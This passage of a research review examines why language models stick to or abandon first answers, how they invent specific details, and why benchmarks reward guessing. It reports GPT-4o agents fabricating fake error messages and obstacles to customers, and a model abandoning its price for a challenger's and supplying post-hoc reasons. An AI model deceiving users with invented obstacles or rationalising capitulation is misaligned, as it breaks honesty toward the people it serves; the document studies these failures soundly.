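GPT-4o and the larger Gemma 3 27B showed both effects. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview also changed its answer less often when the first one was visible (18.1% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it was hidden), but the researchers couldn't measure its confidence. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, did not follow the advice well enough to test. Kumaran and colleagues have since published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

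### Does it matter whose answer it is?

When Kumaran and colleagues told a model that the visible answer came from a different language model of similar size, seeing the answer no longer made the model more likely to keep it. Gemma 3 12B departed from the original answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Simple anchoring predicts that a visible answer would influence the model whoever wrote it, so they take this result as evidence of a drive for self-consistency.

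The new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer, which could explain some of the difference. But two further experiments make other simple explanations less likely.

The first test checked whether the model was just copying its earlier answer. The model had to pick the even number from two two-digit numbers, which it always did correctly on its own. When the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer. Its response therefore depended on the question as well as the earlier answer. It still kept the wrong answer in about a quarter of trials, though in some of those the adviser supported the mistake.

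The second experiment tested whether text in the prompt simply outweighs knowledge stored in the model's parameters. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the facts and the first answer were both in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when its first answer was visible (17.2% of the time) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

Chat software passes a conversation to the model as one text, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, 2026) also tested the effect of ownership, by marking the same answer as either the user's or the model's and measuring the model's confidence in it. Across six open models, confidence was up to 26% higher when the answer was marked as the model's own.

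Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.2, a much newer model than Gemma 3, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its confidence was 0.08 to 0.22 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how they measured it. The answers were identical, so the extra confidence can't reflect better answers. It also made the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it was right.

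In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report that choice-supportive bias varied greatly with the wording of the prompt and how much context the model kept. The bias increased when the agents perceived that they were in control, and it may be weaker in larger models.

Asking a model how sure it is may not expose the problem. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that the probabilities a model computes tracked whether its answer was correct, while the confidence it states in words was closer to a measure of how ready it was to commit to that answer. If the baker asks the model how sure it is of its price and it replies "90%", that figure may be a better guide to whether the model will keep the price than to whether the price is fair.

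### People and models revising under the same rules

In 2023, Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models can't fix their own reasoning without external feedback. Other researchers reported gains from asking models to reflect. *Reflection or Re-Generation* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) returned to the dispute by giving people and models the same two-pass task with the same instructions, a comparison that earlier work had lacked.

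In the first pass, each participant answered a question. In the second, they saw the question again with an earlier answer, and either kept or revised it. That answer was sometimes their own and sometimes came from someone else. There were three tasks:

- Rate the sentiment of a film review from 1 to 10 (908 reviews).
- Read a mathematics question and a selected answer, which may be wrong, and pick which of four lines of reasoning leads to it (709 questions).
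- Answer a question about the timing of events in a passage (250 questions).

The *reflection gain* is the change in score from the first pass to the second, as a percentage of the first score. For film ratings, the score is the mean squared error, and a positive gain means the error fell.

| | Film ratings | Mathematics | Timing of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large | −5.1% | −1.0% | +1.8% |
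| Llama-3.1-405B | −11.5% | 0.0% | −1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −29.2% | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| GPT-4o | −14.8% | −1.8% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −8.4% | +0.6% | −3.0% |
| People (average) | +17.8% | +6.0% | +4.7% |

People improved on all three tasks, and no model did. People also revised less often than the models, but more of their revisions helped.

The people in this comparison were non-expert online workers with plenty of room to improve. Even their revised ratings of film reviews had a larger error than the first attempts of four of the five models. At least some of the second-pass human data also combine people revising their own answers with people revising someone else's, and another person's answer can be new information. The comparison shows that people gained from a second look under these rules, but not that they ended up with better answers than the models.

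All five models are from 2024 or early 2025. Tao and colleagues repeated the mathematics task five times with two newer models. After a second look, GPT-5.2's score fell slightly, from 84.21% to 83.14%, as did GPT-5-mini's, from 96.78% to 96.36%.

Part of the harm came from the wording of the second prompt, which asked participants to agree or disagree with the earlier answer and so may invite disagreement. When Tao and colleagues told the models to revise a film rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models revised far less, and the harm shrank but didn't disappear.

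### A second look or a second draw?

Tao and colleagues tested whether a model does better when given its first answer than when it starts again. They ran both versions ten times. On the mathematics task, the difference was within ordinary variation for four of the five models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse with its first answer (80.9%) than without it (82.9%). They describe self-revision on such tasks as "conditioned re-generation", meaning a new attempt made with the old one included in the input.

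On film ratings, all five models did worse with the earlier answer than without it. On the timing task, four showed no reliable difference, and the fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved from 53.0% to 54.8%. That gain is statistically significant by the paper's own test, although no model gained significantly according to its text.

This is compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models tend to stick to their first answers, because average accuracy can't distinguish a model that keeps every answer from one that starts again. Suppose a model always gets 80 out of 100 questions right and is right half the time on the other 20. On the first pass it gets 90 right. If it keeps every answer, it still has 90. If it answers every question afresh, it also has 90 on average, because about five wrong answers become right and about five right answers become wrong.

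The same example casts doubt on how Tao and colleagues interpret another result. On the mathematics task, models revised wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, which the paper treats as a sign that they can detect their errors. In the example, a fresh attempt changes 5 of the 10 wrong answers and 5 of the 90 right ones, so a wrong answer is nine times as likely to change without any error detection. Wrong answers change more often because they are concentrated among the questions that the model answers inconsistently.

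The difference in instructions also explains part of the apparent conflict. Tao and colleagues' second prompt always describes the earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when the model wrote it. This resembles the condition in which Kumaran and colleagues' effect disappeared. The two experiments are therefore compatible, because a model may hold on to an answer more firmly when the prompt presents it as the model's own than when the prompt attributes it to someone else.

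Tao and colleagues also found that models revised other participants' answers more often than their own, and that this gap was much larger for models than for people. The prompt hid who had written the answer, so attachment to their own work is an unlikely explanation. A simpler one is that a model's second judgment tends to match its first, so it disagrees more with answers from elsewhere.

Anchoring alone doesn't explain the film-rating results. It would keep second-pass ratings close to the first ones, but the models revised often, and their changes moved the ratings further from the true ones. Tao and colleagues suggest that the models drifted toward their own default ratings, though they don't rule out that anchoring on the earlier text contributed. Neither experiment tested the baker's situation, in which a model rereads a long answer that is plainly its own and the user asks only for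 another look.

Tao and colleagues told models whether their mathematics answers were right or wrong. A random guess among the three remaining options would fix a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, and GPT-4o 33.4%, which is about chance. Mistral-Large and Llama fixed only about 17%, so they would have done better by guessing among the other options. Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't show a model where it went wrong.

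Tao and colleagues argue that self-revision fails because, without external information, a model can't become less uncertain about the answer by reading its own output. This is too strong when the question contains everything needed to work out the answer. In a multiplication problem, for example, a second calculation can catch a mistake in the first without any new facts. In the experiments, however, these models rarely used the second pass that way.

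### A suggested price, before and after

In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (July 2026), Maxime Cohen and Eddy Hage-Youssef studied what happens when someone does object. They asked two models to act as a senior pricing strategist and set the launch price of a premium T-shirt. The brief gave a unit cost of $12, a target margin of at least 50–60%, and typical prices for three market categories: fast fashion ($10–35), premium basics ($40–95) and luxury basics ($100–180). The shirt belonged in premium basics. Without a suggested price, the median recommendation was $65 from Claude Haiku 4.5 and $58 from GPT-5.4 Mini.

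The experiment covered more than 350,000 recommendations. Cohen and Hage-Youssef attributed a suggested price to one of seven sources, including an intern, a manager, the consulting firm McKinsey and another language model. In one version, the suggestion came with the brief, before the model had answered. In the other, the model first gave its own price, and the next message read "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and gave the suggested price and its source. If the model kept its price, up to four more messages repeated the suggestion in increasingly assertive terms.

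The table shows how often each model recommended exactly the suggested price. Some rows have two prices, Claude's first and GPT's second, because the researchers scaled moderate suggestions to each model's usual price.

| Suggested price | Claude, before answering | Claude, one challenge | Claude, up to five | GPT, before answering | GPT, one challenge | GPT, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
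| $10 | 0% | 0% | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $30 / $26 | 2.9% | 83.5% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| $52 / $47 | 23.2% | 99.6% | 100% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 68.9% |
| $78 / $70 | 14.8% | 97.5% | 100% | 7.0% | 32.1% | 68.1% |
| $100 / $90 | 0.1% | 63.6% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| $160 | 0% | 12.6% | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the suggestion came first, both models treated it roughly as a sensible adviser would, giving implausible prices less weight. Changing the suggestion from $52 to $78 moved Claude's average price by about 45% of the difference (a version of the Anchor Index that uses means). Changing it from $10 to $160 moved the average by only 4% of the difference. GPT's average moved more, by 69% and 12%.

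After Claude had committed to a price, it stopped weighing the suggestion and mostly accepted it. At $100 and $160, nearly all its answers were either exactly the suggested price or close to the original recommendation, with very few in between. A model averaging its own view with the adviser's would produce many prices in the middle.

There is no correct price for this T-shirt, so accepting $78 from a consulting firm isn't necessarily an error. The problem is inconsistency, because the brief, the suggestion and the source were the same in both versions, and a coherent adviser should reach about the same price whenever the suggestion arrives. However, the early suggestion followed the words "Please also note that", while the later one followed a question that cast doubt on the model's answer. No version introduced the later suggestion neutrally, so the experiment can't separate the effect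 of timing from the effect of being challenged. It also never asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting a price.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a later challenge moved both models substantially more than an early suggestion. For GPT-5.4 Mini, this depends on whether near matches count, because it often settled near a suggestion without matching it. When $70 was suggested first, 85% of its prices were within $2 of $70, compared with about 69% when it committed to its own price and then faced up to five challenges. For the $47 suggestion, the figures were 49% and about 72%. Committing to a price first therefore gave GPT some protection against the high suggestion but not the low one.

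### Who suggested it

When the suggestion came first, a more credible source had a larger effect on Claude's price. A suggestion of $52 lowered the average price by $2.66 if it came from an intern and by $7.92 if it came from McKinsey. After one challenge, the source made almost no difference, and Claude adopted $52 from the intern in 99.0% of conversations and from McKinsey in all of them. The source still made a difference for a less plausible price of $100, which Claude adopted 43.2% of the time from the intern, 79.3% from McKinsey, and 89.6% from an unnamed "previous analysis".

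GPT-5.4 Mini showed nearly the opposite pattern. When the suggestion came first, a suggested price of $70 raised the model's own price by about $11, whether the intern or McKinsey suggested it. After a challenge, the model adopted the intern's $47 in 4.0% of conversations, another language model's in 7.5%, and McKinsey's in 63.0%. Two models that behave similarly on average at the start can therefore react very differently to the same objection.

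Less information didn't make either model more cautious. When the brief gave vague cost ranges, or left out the target margin and customer acquisition cost, the models' own prices hardly changed. They adopted early suggestions at similar or somewhat higher rates, except for GPT at $70, where exact adoption fell by about one percentage point.

### Why $160 succeeded and $10 failed

Claude resisted a price that was far too low ($10) much better than one that was far too high ($160). Among conversations in which it refused the suggested price after the first challenge, it was still refusing after the fifth in 87% of those with the $10 price and 19% of those with the $160 price. GPT-5.4 Mini never accepted either price.

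The brief makes $160 easier to defend than $10, although Cohen and Hage-Youssef describe the two prices as equally indefensible. At $10, the company loses at least $2 on every shirt from the first production run, whereas $160 is wrong for premium basics but within the brief's range for luxury basics. A model can defend $160 by moving the shirt into that category, but no category in the brief would justify $1,000, which Claude always refused. Whether a model accepts a price may depend on whether the brief contains material to justify it.

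In one example of such a justification, Claude first recommended pricing a shirt at $48, which it called competitive for premium basics. The user then asked whether it was sure and said that an intern had suggested $160. Claude changed its price to exactly $160. It now argued that the cotton, the certification and the guarantee placed the shirt among luxury basics, that the gross margin would be 92.5%, and that $48 risked making a distinctive product look ordinary. The margin is correct, since the unit cost is $12. But the shirt had not changed between the two messages, and the new rationale doesn't mention the intern.

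This is post-hoc reasoning, and its cause is visible. A manager who saw only the final recommendation would find a detailed argument for $160 and no sign that the same model had generated an argument for less than a third of that price one message earlier.

These effects may differ in size in the models that companies use for important decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini are small, inexpensive members of their families, and the experiment covered only one product. The paper has been submitted to *Management Science* but not yet published. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tested Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unreliable and showed little systematic response to the price or its source, so the two remaining models are those in which the effect was visible at the start.

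### How one model can be both stubborn and easily moved

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o almost always kept its first answer when the answer was visible and it received no advice, but usually dropped it when advice opposed it. Without advice, it changed its mind 35.2% of the time when its answer was hidden and 0.7% when the answer was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 87.9% and 83.8%, so seeing its answer made little difference.

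Two opposing biases can produce this behaviour. Seeing its first answer makes a model more confident in it, and an objection lowers that confidence too much. Whether the model keeps the answer depends on which effect is larger. In the two Gemma models, the effects nearly cancelled out. After opposing advice, with the first answer visible, Gemma 3 12B's average confidence in that answer was 9 points above the ideal and Gemma 3 27B's was less than 1 point above it. GPT-4o's was 25 points below it. The Gemma models weren't necessarily judging the advice well, because errors in opposite directions on individual questions can still average out close to the ideal.

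A model's confidence in its first answer also affects whether it drops it. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, it almost always switched in response to opposing advice if its confidence was just below a certain threshold, but rarely did if it was just above. The same model can therefore keep its answer to one question and drop its answer to the next. A price for a new T-shirt has no single right answer, so a model is likely to be less sure of it than of a well-known fact. That might help explain why Claude abandoned its prices so readily, although Cohen and Hage-Youssef didn't test this.

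It is less clear why objections carry so much weight. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may train models to defer. They also point out that ordinary sycophancy should make a model overweight both agreement and disagreement, whereas the models they tested overweighted only disagreement. They did not compare models trained with and without human feedback, so the suggestion remains untested.

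The second opinion the bakery owner gets therefore depends mostly on how the owner asks for it. If the owner says "Take another look," the model will probably repeat €27,000 with more confidence than before. If the owner says "Are you sure? My brother-in-law says €20,000," the model might switch to €20,000 and give reasons for it. That would be closer to the €18,000 that comparable ovens sell for, but only because the brother-in-law happened to name a better price. If he had said €29,000, the model could have raised the offer instead.

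## Why do models invent specific details?

The bakery owner's model could draw on the asking price in the prompt when it recommended €27,000, but it had no basis for the 2021 survey or the figure of 94%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical explanation of such inventions. It argues that pretraining leads a model to write some falsehoods even if every text it learns from is true, and that post-training doesn't remove them all because the usual tests reward guessing.

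In the first example in "Why Language Models Hallucinate", DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### From writing statements to checking them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with a task that looks easier, deciding whether a finished statement is valid. A model that writes well can also check statements, because it gives valid ones a high probability and false ones a low probability. So if some kinds of statement are hard to check, a model must make errors when it writes them.

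To make this exact, they take a set of plausible statements and divide it into valid ones, V, and errors, E. The checker faces an exam in which half the items come from true training text and half are errors picked at random. It accepts a statement if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate in checking − |V|/|E| − δ

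The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the gap between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements appear in true text.

The factor of two comes from the two mistakes a checker can make:

- It accepts an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model must have given this one a probability above 1/|E|, or the checker would have rejected it. The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the writing error rate as to the checking error rate.
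- It rejects a valid statement. Say such statements make up a share r of true text, and so r/2 of the exam. A calibrated model also writes statements from below the threshold at a rate of about r. Each valid statement there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so all of them together can fill only |V|/|E| of that share. Errors fill the rest.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives every date a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is just below that, so the checker rejects them all, including the valid one, and its misclassification rate is 50%. The formula then gives a writing error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. Picking a date at random gives the same error rate, since it is wrong 364 times in 365.

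The bound is weak when there are few ways to be wrong. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1, which cancels the rest of the bound, so Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to spell from examples because spelling follows patterns, but learning a thousand birthdays doesn't help it predict another. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the model's error rate from the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

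Suppose a collection holds 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday it states only once. An estimator that Alan Turing devised implies that about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people the collection hasn't covered yet. A *base model*, which has had only pretraining, imitates that source, so it will write about uncovered people at a similar rate and nearly always give the wrong date. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, one should therefore expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The facts seen once are used to estimate how many facts the model never saw, and they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

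The 20% is a rounded version of the theorem. If s is the singleton rate, N the number of training examples and |E| the number of wrong answers to each question, then with 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If the singleton rate s is 20%, each question has 364 possible wrong dates and the model is perfectly calibrated, the minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million training examples and about 19% with a billion. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so for facts of this kind the theory doesn't require a much higher one.

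### What the proof assumes

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real data do contain errors, which a model can copy, so this assumption strengthens the conclusion. The theorem also assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers, with only one way to write it. Birthdays fit this assumption well, but an oven's failure rate fits it less well because a model could make a fair estimate from similar ovens.

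The calibration error, δ, matters most. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small after pretraining. If a model gave too much probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling all those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training should already have done so. Post-training doesn't tend to keep δ small, and OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse after it.

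The floor therefore applies to base models, not to the products people use. A program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise answers "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain summary of the paper, says that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. Such a model would be miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, since it would answer "I don't know" more often than its training text did, but avoiding hallucinations is worth that miscalibration.

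Models also make errors on questions that don't depend on arbitrary facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Counting letters is hard for the model because it reads tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got the answer right by spelling the word out.

### Why guessing survives post-training

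Post-training teaches models to admit ignorance to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage it. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

If a model is 60% sure of a date, and a correct answer earns 1 point while an error loses L points, a guess earns 0.6 − 0.4 × L points on average.

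| Cost of an error | Average score for guessing | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

With no penalty, even a 1% chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. In general, a guess pays only if the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% when an error costs one point, 75% when it costs three and 90% when it costs nine. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of two for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives three.)

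Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science knowledge, mathematics and programming, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might give some, but its rubric could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. The researchers conclude that adding another hallucination test won't help much while the main leaderboards reward bluffing. They want those leaderboards to penalise errors and the questions to state the penalty.

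### The later version and its critics

A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a question with a stated penalty an *open rubric*. They tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions such as which years Santa Anna was vice president.

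In one simple remedy, the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. With ordinary questions, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14%, but also cut its right answers from 49% to 42%. Both also fell for the other three models, so a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank the safer versions lower. With an open rubric, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty.

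That last result is less clear-cut than it looks. When the rubric set no penalty, the researchers told the model never to abstain and had it choose the better of its two answers, which is a different remedy from the one that lowered accuracy. The penalty also accounted for much of the result without being announced, since taking one point off for each error in the ordinary answers already favoured the remedy in all four models.

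Stating the penalty for an error did help when the penalty was one point. Without the remedy, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four models still guessed too much despite being told the penalty. They scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining every time.

The experiment shows which version of a model scores higher under each kind of marking. It did not test whether a change in marking would lead developers to train models that hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to real use.

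Kalai and colleagues make a second concession, about citations. Authors publicise their work, so the title of an article usually appears in many places, and the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet models are well known for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but it means that the floor from facts seen once doesn't explain invented references, one of the most familiar kinds of hallucinated detail.

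In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate?*, Bhavsar accepts the mathematics but objects that developers already work around these limits by letting models look things up and reason step by step. The 2025 paper had anticipated this objection, noting that searches sometimes find nothing, in which case right-or-wrong marking still rewards a guess.

Other theorists have taken up an earlier form of the argument, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024. *Innovation* (2026) uses their strict definition, under which a model trained on Wikipedia text hallucinates whenever it makes a statement, even a true one, that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

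### Why the invention is so precise

One reason the model told the baker "94%" rather than "most" is that each kind of text calls for particular details. "Was born on" calls for a date, a dependency file calls for a version number, and a research finding calls for a source and a percentage. These forms appear thousands of times in training data, so a model learns them well even where it hasn't learned the fact.

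A model that doesn't know a date spreads probability across possible dates, and sampling picks one. The words "15 June" look the same whether the model gave them a probability of 95% or 0.3%. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, each gave a university, a year and a title that sounded like computer science. ChatGPT got the university right, but all three titles and years were wrong.

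The way tests are marked also pushes models toward precise answers. If a question requires a date, "sometime in autumn" might earn nothing even when it is true, while a guess of "September 30" could be marked correct.

Kalai and colleagues argue that writing one word at a time doesn't fully explain invented details, because people also produce one word at a time and the theorem holds for any method of fitting a model to text. A model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" can't finish the sentence accurately if it doesn't know the birthday. The wording makes the error take the form of a date, but the error occurs because the model lacks the knowledge.

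### Software that doesn't exist

Programming makes invented details easy to study because a researcher can check whether a package exists. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible requests and gave them to 17 models that anyone can download. Some requests named a package that didn't exist. Others asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. Another 91 requests closely resembled these but could be fulfilled.

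The models wrote ungrounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. In the remaining 15%, they found a sound answer, for example by correcting a misspelled name. They wrongly refused solvable requests only 1 time in 1,547.

The models invented the kinds of details that real documentation contains. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered a request for a fictional Rust package, regex_jit, with a dependency line for version 0.1.0 and a comment on how the package compiled its patterns. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b supported a false claim about processor memory writes by quoting the Intel manual as saying that such a write "is guaranteed to be atomic on all current Intel-64 processors". MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17 models, attributed a fictional security package to Microsoft.

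Larger models hallucinated less often, but the improvement was mostly on one kind of request. The table shows the share of requests that led to a hallucination. The last column covers JavaScript and Rust packages, which the column before it also includes.

| Model size (parameters) | Impossible in theory | Plausible but nonexistent | Nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
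| 14–32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

This fits the distinction between patterns and arbitrary facts. Textbooks repeat the famous impossibility results, and a model can apply them to new cases. But no rule lets a model infer whether somebody has published a package called dotenv-vault-lite, and 16 of the 17 models wrote instructions for using it. They seem to have done so because the name looks right. Models invented content for 94% of the fictional JavaScript packages but fell for only 14% of misspelled names of real packages.

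Besides missing knowledge, the prompt itself can lead a model to invent details. A request to use a package presupposes that the package exists, so a model that complies also accepts that assumption, as with Kim and Torr's questions about MSG. Wording mattered too, with hallucinations more common when the prompt presented the task as routine work for internal documentation (64%) than when it came from someone learning the language (43%). The two figures come from different tasks because each prompt had only one wording, but the rate was still higher for the documentation prompts after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of task.

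In 19% of the hallucinations, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. In 66% it gave no warning. These two figures are approximate, because the language model that sorted the responses matched human labels for the type of behaviour only 67% of the time. It matched them 94% of the time on whether a response was a hallucination, a refusal or a correct answer. The benchmark leaves out the leading commercial models, whose rates could be quite different.

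### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. They studied *features*, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. Features that push the model toward saying it can't answer were active by default. When a question named a familiar person, features for known entities suppressed these default features.

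The model answered basketball when researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer when they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up. When they artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. When Lindsey and colleagues asked their model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it recognised his name but gave a famous paper by other people. On this account, the riskiest questions are about things a model recognises but knows little about. The same mechanism might explain why dotenv-vault-lite fooled so many models, since dotenv is a popular real package, but Dasu and colleagues didn't examine the internal workings of the models they tested. Lindsey and colleagues studied only one model, which newer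 ones have since replaced.

### When the prompt rules out the honest answer

A model can also invent a detail when it has the truth available but its instructions forbid sharing it. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) began with an odd incident in a J.P. Morgan test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. A user threatened that the connection would end unless the agent handed over some information. The agent replied three times with what looked like a software error, including a memory address, then carried on normally once the user offered a password. According to the researchers, no such errors had occurred.

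They then built a controlled version in which a bank's agent must help a customer with billing, but the software blocks it from opening the billing records. A second language model plays the increasingly frustrated customer. They raise the pressure over nine levels by adding instructions one by one, and the later instructions rule out honest replies, such as stepping out of character or saying that bank policy forbids the request.

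The researchers counted no fabricated obstacles in 360 turns at the first four levels. GPT-4o revealed data from its prompt, admitted to being an AI or sent the customer elsewhere. After they removed the billing data and penalised breaks in character, it began to invent obstacles. It told one customer that a "hand-off" between the customer record system and the billing module was taking longer than expected. Its prompt mentioned only a screen with a loading symbol, and no billing module.

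Fabrication appeared in six of eight 60-turn sessions. It affected 14 of 240 turns in the four sessions at the lower pressure level and 71 of 240 in the four at the higher level. At the higher level, the prompt showed fragments of error messages, and GPT-4o completed them with an invented 30-second timeout and retry mechanism, again filling in details that the prompt had left out.

Rodríguez and colleagues call the behaviour spontaneous, which is too strong because one early level permits plausible explanations, the next hints at strategies of this kind, and a later one includes examples. However, GPT-4o didn't fabricate at the first two of these levels while it still had other ways to reply, so permission alone wasn't enough. The counts also depend on what one treats as fabrication. At the fifth level the agent cited "audit restrictions" that its prompt didn't contain, but the paper's table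 records no fabrication there.

All of this evidence comes from GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the situation is common. A company may tell its agent always to help, never to discuss its instructions and never to refer a customer elsewhere. If a database then fails, an invented reason may be the only reply that satisfies every rule.

### How often do models answer when they don't know?

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. It doesn't show whether the model abstained or answered wrongly on the rest. The share of those remaining questions that it answered wrongly is a more useful measure of hallucination.

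Kalai and colleagues published scores from which one can work out both. With a one-point penalty, a model's score is its right answers minus its wrong ones, so subtracting that score from its accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. These are the results on SimpleQA without the remedy or a stated rubric, accurate to within a few points because the published scores are rounded:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
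|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most SimpleQA questions correctly and almost never abstained. Claude Opus 4.5 answered the fewest correctly but abstained on about half of the rest, so the two models gave false answers at similar rates, 28% and 30% of all questions. On questions that neither can answer, such as how many ovens of one make still run after fifteen years, only abstaining helps.

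Somewhat newer models show the same split. The website Live in the Future reports results from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the independent company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly, was 86%, which is about 37% of the whole test. The hallucination rate was 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, and newer models have succeeded all three.

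The two abilities are also separate when the model is given the facts. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, filled a database with invented facts, generated documents such as leases from it, and questioned more than 30 models about them. Because the documents came from the database, Roig knew which facts they didn't contain. Some models that were good at finding facts in the documents still made up facts that weren't there. The baker's model might likewise find the going price in a folder of past oven sales and still cite a survey that isn't in the folder.

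## Why do invented details go unchecked?

A model that invents a detail, such as the bakers' survey, could notice it while writing, or later, when it uses the figure for something else. Another model or the baker could also question it. Kalai and colleagues argue that models invent details partly because common tests reward lucky guesses, but someone acts on an invented detail only if both models and the baker miss it.

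### While the model is writing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested whether models state things that they would reject if asked about them separately. They gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is this number prime? The numbers were all primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator represent a certain state and attend a certain college? The answer was always no.
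- Can you get from one city to another using the 12 one-way flights listed? The answer was always no.

A model that answered wrongly could support its answer only with a specific false claim, such as one about a factor, a senator's name or a flight. For example, GPT-4 said that 9,677 isn't prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked about the false claim alone in a new session, GPT-4 said that 13 isn't a factor of 9,677.

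| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims recognised | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
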